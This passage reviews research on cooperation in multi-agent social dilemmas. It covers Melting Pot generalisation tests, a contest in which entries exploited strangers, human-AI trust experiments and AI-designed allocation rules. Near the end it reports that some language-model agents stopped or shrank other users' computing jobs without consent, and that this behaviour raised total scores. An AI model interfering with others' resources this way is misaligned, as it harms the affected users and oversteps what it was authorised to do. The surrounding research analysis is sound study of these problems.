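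The same prosocial algorithm's score fell from 189 to 14 when every agent in the group was a copy of one agent. The agents in the original group had probably divided the work, so a group of copies would have had too many cleaners or too few.

The best response to altruistic hosts, who clean the river and rarely eat apples, is to eat them. An agent that had trained with these hosts earned 723, nearly twice as much as any agent new to them. Selfish agents had earned nothing in training, so they had probably had little practice at picking apples, even though this scenario might seem to suit them well.

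In Harvest, prosocial groups earned three to four times as much as selfish groups when they played with familiar co-players. Two greedy visitors removed most of this lead, and six reversed it. When an agent leaves the last apple in a patch, a less restrained visitor can take it. The designers of the scenario recommend firing the time-out beam at greedy visitors that approach a patch, but agents that trained only with restrained co-players would have had little reason to learn this. The selfish agents' returns barely changed, but only because they were already so low. Even agents that acted at random earned 30 when they filled every place.

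In a version of Harvest where a single agent can guard a room of apples, however, selfish agents did better than prosocial ones in every test. This may be because an agent that controls an entrance doesn't have to rely on others' restraint.

The most extreme reversal came in Stag Hunt, where hunting stag yields a high reward only if the partner also hunts stag, while hunting hare is safe. With one algorithm, prosocial agents earned 41.6 among themselves, and selfish agents earned 29.5. But a prosocial agent placed among seven hare hunters earned only 2.4, while a selfish agent in the same position earned 26.4. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

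Across all the games, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones in both versions of Melting Pot, although they did better in Cleanup. Leibo and colleagues also found that the background bots earned more on average when playing with prosocial agents, an important benefit that the score leaves out.

### A contest that rewarded the wrong thing

A public contest in 2023 showed the effect of leaving out the strangers' returns. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 unseen scenarios in four games, including Cleanup and the berry-planting game that Vinitsky and colleagues studied. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

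The winning entry used a separate set of hand-written rules for each game instead of learning, and these rules included a way to tell its own agents from strangers. High-scoring teams often left the background bots with low returns. In one video, two focal agents cooperated only with each other, eliminating the one stranger present and then sharing the territory.

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between their own group and strangers, and had not considered that hand-written rules could. They recommend that future contests also count what the strangers earn. They suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the ones teams had practiced on.

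Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to find out which social abilities the entries had. Trivedi and colleagues had already labelled each scenario with the abilities it demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention, and Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels. Their model predicts an entry's score in a scenario as

Λ = Πⱼ [(1 − δⱼ)ρ + δⱼθⱼ],

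where the product runs over the seven demands, δⱼ is 1 if the scenario makes demand j and 0 otherwise, θⱼ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and ρ is a "base chance" of success without it. The entries with the highest scores had a high ρ, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leaders may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not call for cooperation.

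This conclusion fits what Trivedi and colleagues saw in the videos, but it partly follows from how the model is constructed. A scenario with only one of the seven demands has a predicted score of θρ⁶, so an entry with high scores tends to get a high ρ regardless of its social abilities. The differences in reciprocity and convention following are better evidence that the ranking did not measure cooperation.

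Researchers still use Melting Pot bots to test new methods. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested agents that predict a partner's intention. With three unfamiliar bots as partners in a two-player mining game, these agents did better than the other methods compared. In SocialJax's version of the game, agents can mine iron alone or earn more by mining gold together, so the main difficulty is probably coordinating with a partner rather than resisting the temptation to exploit one.

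### Training against varied partners

An agent that has met many kinds of partner in training should find fewer strangers surprising. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani and colleagues (2023) used social preferences to create that variety. They gave each bot the reward

r cos θ + r̄ sin θ,

where r is its own reward, r̄ is the average reward of the others, and θ is its social value orientation. At 75°, a bot gives a weight of 0.26 to its own reward and 0.97 to the others'. At −15°, it gives 0.97 to its own and −0.26 to the others', so it gains slightly from their losses. Unlike the formula of McKee and colleagues, this one has no target ratio and no smoothing.

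The researchers trained bots with angles from −15° to 75°, or up to 90° in one game, and froze them. They then trained a new agent alongside these bots to maximize only its own reward, and tested it with unfamiliar bots from Melting Pot. For comparison, they trained other agents alongside selfish bots. The table gives average scores, scaled so that the worst agent in each scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1.

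| Game | Trained against varied bots | Trained against selfish bots | Ordinary selfish agent | Trained on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

Training with varied partners produced the highest-scoring newcomer only in Stag Hunt. The lead was small and came from three training runs, so it could be chance. The difference in behaviour was clearer. Agents trained with varied bots hunted stag with partners that also hunted it and avoided it with partners that didn't, while agents trained only with selfish bots always chose the safe option.

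In Chicken, agents with varied training also adapted to their partners, but they did so by giving way to aggressive partners and exploiting those that gave way. This is the selfish best response, so agents that learn to adapt to strangers do not necessarily learn to cooperate with them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the varied bots used in training cooperated or defected regardless of what their partner did. With this study's payoffs, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so the new agents learned always to defect. But many of the test bots reciprocate. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, while constant cooperation earns 3 every round and has the higher total from the third round on. Agents can't discover this if no training partner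 responds to their behavior.

In the mushroom game, where some mushrooms feed the eater and others feed the rest of the group, variety in skill helped more than variety in preferences. When Madhushani and colleagues added half-trained versions of the bots, scores rose from 0.62 to 0.76 with bots that had varied preferences and from 0.61 to 0.85 with selfish bots. In the other three games, adding half-trained versions usually lowered the score slightly.

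*PopGen* (2026) uses language models to generate partners with different behaviours and tests the trained agents on partners they have not met. The games it describes, such as agreeing on a place to meet, reward coordination and give agents little incentive to free ride.

### Language models in new social situations

Language models are easier to test in new situations because they can read a description of each one. A policy trained on one Melting Pot game usually can't be moved to another, because the observations and available actions may differ.

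The organisers of the Melting Pot contest followed it in 2024 with one for language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest used Concordia, a simulator in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do and a "game master" program decides what happens. It had five settings: choosing a pub with friends, haggling, forming a state, organising a labour action and taking part in a reality show. Participants wrote the code around the language model, such as its memory and instructions, but did not supply the model itself.

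The organisers again tested agents as residents and as visitors, with unfamiliar co-players that included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. They also held back scenarios for the final evaluation, so agents had to cope with new contexts as well as new partners. Unlike Melting Pot, the contest used only situations designed to reward agents for finding mutual gains, so an agent should not have been able to win by exploiting altruists.

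Some agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. These agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. The 2026 tests in OpenSocialJax used newer models but teamed each one with copies of itself, so they don't show how those models perform with unfamiliar partners.

Another approach is to train a moral preference into a model in one game and test whether it carries over to others. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma with different moral rewards. A utilitarian reward depends on the players' total payoff, while a deontological reward penalises breaking a rule, such as the rule against defecting on a partner who has just cooperated. According to *MoralReason* (2025), the model applied what it had learned to other games, but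 the games were so similar that this is weak evidence of general moral behaviour.

The payoffs in Madhushani and colleagues' games show why similarity matters. In their Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, the total payoff is highest when both players cooperate, so a model that has only learned to choose "cooperate" will look utilitarian in both games. In their version of Chicken, two cooperators earn 6 in total, while a cooperator and a defector earn 7. A utilitarian pair would want exactly one player to defect, so this game could distinguish a utilitarian preference from a habit of cooperating.

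The choice of game also affects whether selfishness can be detected. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on the choices of a selfish player and the other on those of a moral player. In the ultimatum game, the selfish version still proposed equal splits, which was consistent with its beliefs about the other player. As with human proposers, we cannot infer a preference for fairness from a fair offer alone.

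A moral preference that carries over may still leave a model vulnerable. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. The prosocial learners in Harvest had the same weakness.

### Inequity-averse agents among strangers

None of these studies tests inequity-averse agents with partners from outside their training group. Hughes and colleagues' agents could not take part in Melting Pot without changes, because they need their co-players' smoothed rewards as an input, which the test scenarios don't provide. Mohamed and colleagues' agents could take part unchanged, since after training they need only their own view of the game.

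Once training ends, the penalties for inequality no longer change an agent's policy, so a guilty agent's behaviour among strangers depends on what it learned from the guilt penalty during training. It may have learned to clean whenever the river is dirty and nobody else is cleaning, which would be useful in almost any group. Or it may have learned to leave the cleaning to two particular companions, which would not help a group without them.

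Guilty agents are easy to exploit even in training, so they would probably do no better than prosocial agents among greedy strangers. Envious agents might do better in Harvest, because they have already learned to fine agents that eat quickly, which is close to what the Melting Pot paper recommends against greedy visitors. But they might also fine a careful stranger in a rich patch, and a stranger that fired back could start the kind of fight that probably ruined some of Mohamed and colleagues' groups. A simple first test would mix envious agents from one training run with selfish and prosocial agents from others, and measure what each type earns.

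## People and learning agents in the same dilemma

Unlike the bots in Melting Pot, people may treat a partner differently just because it is a machine. If an agent has learned to cooperate, people might cooperate in return, or they might exploit the agent. Researchers have mostly studied this with simple programs and agents that have a social value orientation, rather than with inequity-averse agents.

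### Sharing with a machine

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues paid Americans to play one-shot games with either another person or an AI. The AI cooperated about as often as people had in the same role, so in practice only the label on the partner differed.

In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between giving both players 70 points and keeping 100 points while the first player gets nothing. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues later ran this game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). The table shows how often people cooperated.

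| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |

Mistrust doesn't explain the American results. The second player in the Trust game chooses after the first has cooperated, and in the other games Americans expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. They apparently wanted more points for themselves rather than to beat the AI, since they cooperated with it about as often as with a person in Stag Hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner leaves the partner with nothing but cuts the player's own score from 100 to 50.

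Inequity aversion offers one explanation. A second player who takes the 100 points ends up 100 ahead. That outcome is worth 100 − 100β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, so anyone with a β above 0.3 should choose the equal split. If the player doesn't compare their payoff with the machine's, the 100β penalty disappears and taking the 100 is better at any β. Karpus and colleagues find this plausible but note that inequity aversion doesn't fully explain cooperation between people either. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, only 40% have a β above 0.3, yet 75% of second players shared with a person. People may also think that a human partner gave something up by cooperating, while a machine only did what its programmers intended.

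In Japan, the gap between people and AI in the Trust game was not statistically significant. Karpus and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the exploitation of machines as absent there, because a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the Trust game. Japanese players who had exploited an AI also rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The researchers reused the American data from the earlier study, so the two groups also played at different times.

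It's also unclear whom the players thought they were hurting, since an AI has no use for money. In a follow-up, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning for an institution, and second players in the Trust game still exploited it. People might behave differently if the AI's loss fell on a particular person they could picture instead of an institution.

### Norms about helping machines

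Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, ran five studies with 7,917 people to find out whether norms of sharing and punishing extend to machines. Their game has four roles:

- A Beneficiary starts with nothing.
- A Helper can give the Beneficiary half of their money or keep it all.
- A Punisher who sees a Helper keep everything can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the Helper's.
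- A Trustor learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send them. The amount triples, and the recipient chooses how much to return.

Simple programs, or bots, could take any role except Trustor. When the Beneficiary was a person, 86% of Helpers shared, compared with 59% when it was a bot. Punishers punished 48% of people who refused to share with a person and 27% of those who refused to share with a bot.

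Sharing with a bot also earned Helpers less trust. Trustors sent 68% of their money to Helpers who had shared with a person and 14% to those who hadn't, a difference of 54 percentage points. When the Beneficiary was a bot, the difference was 36 points, mostly because Trustors sent more to Helpers who hadn't shared. Helpers therefore had less incentive to share with a bot.

Makovi and colleagues then told some Trustors that most people in an earlier study thought Helpers should share. In one experiment, bots earned 55 points of trust by sharing with people when Trustors got this message, up from 44 without it. In another, people earned 46 points by sharing with bots, up from 37. Neither effect appeared in both experiments. The second experiment excluded participants who didn't believe the message. Those who remained may have been more trusting to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect.

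These two experiments measured trust in those who share. Stating the norm made sharing more rewarding, so it might lead more people to share with machines, but neither experiment measured whether people shared more.

### Which agents people choose as partners

Outside the laboratory, people can often refuse to deal with a machine. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins with learning agents to see which agents they wanted as partners. Two agents with a target angle of 0° had learned to take every coin, while two with a target of 45° had learned to leave the partner's coins alone. One agent of each kind played as trained, and the other had half of its actions replaced, which made it clumsy.

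Across two experiments, 200 people played with all four agents, rated them and said which they preferred. In another, 301 people each played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

People rated the 45° agents as much warmer and preferred them. In the experiment where participants could actually choose whether to play another round with the same agent, each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that they did. Ratings of warmth and competence accounted for about 24% of the variation in these choices, while a participant's own score accounted for about 10%. This comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because someone who has just enjoyed a game is likely both to rate the partner as warm and to want another round.

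An agent's competence made no difference to the real choice, and in the first two experiments people slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent, once the analysis controlled for warmth. McKee and colleagues had not expected this, but the rules of Coins may explain it. A skilled selfish agent takes more of its partner's coins than a clumsy one, and people preferred the clumsy selfish agent.

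Some participants wrote that they felt bad about taking coins from the generous agents, which conflicts with the low guilt that Karpus and colleagues measured among Americans. The difference may come from the games. In Coins, a person spends a minute watching an agent pass up coins, while in the Trust game the agent's generosity is a single choice on a screen. How a machine presents itself also seems to matter. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which agents that displayed emotions such as joy and sadness got almost as much cooperation as people did.

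People also want machines to be fair to others, even when this costs them money. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants in the ultimatum game rejected unfair offers more often if they knew that their answers would train an AI to make offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. These participants kept rejecting unfair offers more often in a later session, after learning that their answers would no longer train the AI. This is a problem for designers who want to estimate envy (α) from human choices, because someone who rejects a low offer to train an AI to be fair appears to have a higher α than they would show in an ordinary game.

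### Agents that rearrange a network

Learning agents can also influence cooperation without being players. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to recommend which players should be connected. Sixteen people played 15 rounds on a network. In each round, a player could either pay 0.05 per neighbour to give each of them 0.1, or pay nothing. The agent then suggested links to add or remove, which the players could accept or refuse.

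The researchers trained the agent on simulated players fitted to human data, because learning from real groups would have taken too long. They then compared it with three simpler methods in new human groups. Across all the groups, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start.

| Source of recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
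| Rule that separates cooperators from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned agent | 13 | 77.7% |

The agent almost always recommended linking two cooperators and cutting links between two defectors. It was lenient with defectors at first and often recommended linking them to cooperators, but did so less often as the game went on. A typical defector ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

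Defection remained profitable under this arrangement. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns 0.05 per neighbour, and a defector earns the same total with half as many cooperating neighbours. In the agent's networks, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators, yet cooperation rose. The players may have cooperated because their neighbours did, out of fairness or conformity, but the experiment did not measure their motives.

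McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the agent's leniency, and it worked equally well in 14 more groups. Cooperation declined when they added as many links as the agent had but ignored who cooperated. The success therefore seems to come from the lenient treatment of defectors, not just the number of links.

Separating cooperators from defectors has worked better elsewhere. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) added bots to some of 64 networks with 1,024 people. Each bot had only local information and intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee and colleagues based their separating rule on this work, but cooperation fell under it, possibly because they used a central planner instead of bots among the players.

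### A rule that people voted for

Another way to influence a group is to change how it divides what it produces. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to design a rule that people would vote for. In a game with four players, one player received 10 coins every round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The players put some of their coins into a fund, which grew by 60% before the rule divided it among them.

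The researchers compared the learned rule with three simpler ones. Suppose the rich player gets 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others get 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins.

| Division of the fund | Rich player gets back | Each other player gets back | Rich player's total | Rich player's total after contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
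| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| By share of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

Equal division rewards free riding. Division by coins contributed removes that incentive but preserves the initial inequality. The rule in the last row measures what people gave against what they could have given, much as Demir and colleagues' normalised rewards measure what agents earned against what they could have earned. But it gives the rich player a reason to stop contributing, which shrinks the fund for everyone.

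The learned rule was closest to the one in the last row, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. In tests with 2,508 new players, it won 66.2% of votes against equal division, 60.8% against division by coins contributed and 54.5% against division by share. When the players' incomes were most unequal, it had no clear advantage over division by share.

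Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players that only maximised their own earnings. With unequal incomes, this rule paid the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes, and neglected the rich one. When real people played under this rule, the rich players stopped contributing and everyone suffered. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human players.

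In games with 244 new players, 63.3% also preferred the learned rule to human referees. The referees were 61 former players whom the researchers trained to divide the fund and paid for each vote they won. They were less willing than the rule to give rich players a low payout, and they gave too little to poor players who contributed most of what they had.

A majority vote can still ignore a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest building protections for minorities into the training objective. In their game, the rich player had some protection because the others needed that player's contributions, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not.

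### Keeping a common pool alive

The fund in that experiment started again in every round, so a bad rule could not destroy it. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a pool that can run out. The pool starts full, at 200 units. In each round, an agent or a fixed rule gives some or all of it to four players. They keep what they like and return the rest, which grows by 40%.

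If the whole pool is divided equally, each player gets 50 and can keep about 14 without shrinking the pool. If one player keeps all 50 while the others keep only about 14, the pool falls to 150 and everyone's next share to 37.5, so the free rider still gets as much as the players who returned money. A proportional rule avoids this by basing each share on what the player returned in the last round. But a player who returns nothing then has nothing to return in the next round, and so gets nothing in every later round.

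Koster and colleagues tested both rules, an equal mixture of the two, and a learned agent. Each managed 40 groups of four people for up to 40 rounds.

- With equal shares, all four players were still active at the end in 5% of groups.
- With the mixture, they were still active in 30% of groups.
- With the proportional rule, 60% of pools survived, but never with all four players.
- With the learned agent, 65% of pools survived, and just over half of these still had all four players.

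Players kept about two and a half times as much in total under the learned agent as under the proportional rule, and their shares were more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The researchers trained the agent only to maximise the total that players kept, so it learned to promote equality without a built-in preference for it. Equality probably helped to raise the total because a player who is out of the game can't add to the pool.

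The agent adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. It often cut off players who returned too little, but only briefly. The researchers later wrote a simple rule with the same features, which worked as well and was more popular with players. As in the network experiment, people could get most of the benefit without having to trust a neural network they didn't understand.

### When every user has an agent

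Many people now use language-model agents to act for them, and those agents may compete over a shared resource. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams of agents, one per user, against a single coordinator serving everyone. They tested five models in 77 scenarios, with simulated users and no human participants. Depending on the scenario, the shared resource was a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

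The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could send each other messages. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient was seen in time and the patient who made way got a new appointment.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
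|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness explains little of the failure, although the results look like a social dilemma. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that does nothing is not free riding, because its own user gets nothing either. In the group orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had the message in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%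 of failed Opus 5 cases, while retrying alone fixed 46%.

Other problems also had simple remedies. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95%, higher than the coordinator's. Teams working on the software queue did better than the coordinator when every agent had the order of priority and a lead agent announced which change to drop. These remedies need someone with authority over all the agents, and there may be no such person when the users come from different companies.

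Some behaviour did resemble aggression. In the computing budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than others in the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the total might encourage agents to interfere with other users' jobs.

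Paliskara and colleagues compared separate agents with a coordinator, not with people acting for themselves, so their study also doesn't show that people would do better without agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people's choices more prosocial in a game where a group must raise enough money to avoid a likely loss. The two findings are compatible because agents may act more generously than their users would and still fail to coordinate.

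### Whose reward to compare with whose

A designer who gives a machine inequity aversion in a mixed group of people and machines must decide who counts as a player in the formula. One option is to treat the machine's own reward like anyone else's, but the scale of that reward is arbitrary. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 unit for each parcel and a person nearby earns 10 dollars in total. After five parcels, the robot is 5 behind. If its designers set the reward at 100 units per parcel instead, it is 490 ahead. Multiplying all its rewards by 100 would not change what a selfish robot does, but it switches an inequity-averse robot's penalty from the one for having less than others (envy) to the one for having more (guilt).

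Counting the machine among those who receive a share can also leave less for people, as it did when Tłuczek and colleagues' learning principal took an equal share for itself. A company could use the same reasoning to claim a larger share for its own machines.

The main reason to count a machine's reward is that the machine might have interests. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* argues that exploiting an artificial carer can wrong the machine itself, not only reflect badly on its user. But even if some machines have interests, a reward signal need not measure them, because designers choose it to shape behaviour. Most people don't seem to think that simple programs want anything. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in the study by Makovi and colleagues gave an average of 26 to the statement that bots desire money, and 65 to the statement that bots behave as if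 they do.

A better option for most machines is to compare people's outcomes with other people's. An agent acting for a user would enter that user's gains and losses in the formula, and a machine that manages a shared resource would leave itself out. The formula would then at least compare amounts in units people use, such as money or time. It still wouldn't show how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one, and the machine would still have to estimate benefits it can't see.

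Even if the machine is left out of the comparison, people still have reasons not to exploit it. When it acts for someone, that person bears the loss. Karpus and colleagues also point out that machines may learn from how people treat them. If people exploit cooperative machines, later versions could learn to cooperate less.

### Machines that punish people

A machine could solve the second-order free-rider problem, since its designers can make it enforce a rule even when people would rather leave the punishing to others. People seem willing to accept this, at least in simple games. In the game with Helpers and Punishers, bots that punished people for not sharing gained 19 percentage points of trust, compared with 21 for human punishers. The popular redistribution rule also withheld money from free riders more readily than human referees did.

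But the network experiment suggests that punishment is sometimes unnecessary. The rule that separated defectors from cooperators did worse than the agent that gave defectors a small group of cooperative neighbours. The learned manager of the common pool excluded people but soon let them back in. Permanent exclusion under the proportional rule kept some pools from running out but left most of the group with nothing.

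Another objection is that a machine could punish someone by mistake. In these games, a computer records exactly how much each person gave, so it can identify a free rider with certainty. Outside the games, someone who contributes little may be poor or ill, or may have helped in a way that the machine didn't record. People who think a punishment is unfair may also retaliate, as some probably did in Herrmann and colleagues' experiments. The machine's owner or other users could then suffer for its error.

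Consent also matters. Players in the network experiment could refuse any recommendation, and those in the redistribution experiment voted on the rule. Koster and colleagues explicitly reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide whether to adopt an AI-designed rule. The case for letting a machine punish people is strongest when they have chosen the rule, can appeal against mistakes and risk only a brief loss of benefits.

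Envy meets none of these conditions. A machine as envious as the agents in Hughes et al. could have a reason to punish a person just for doing slightly better than it did.
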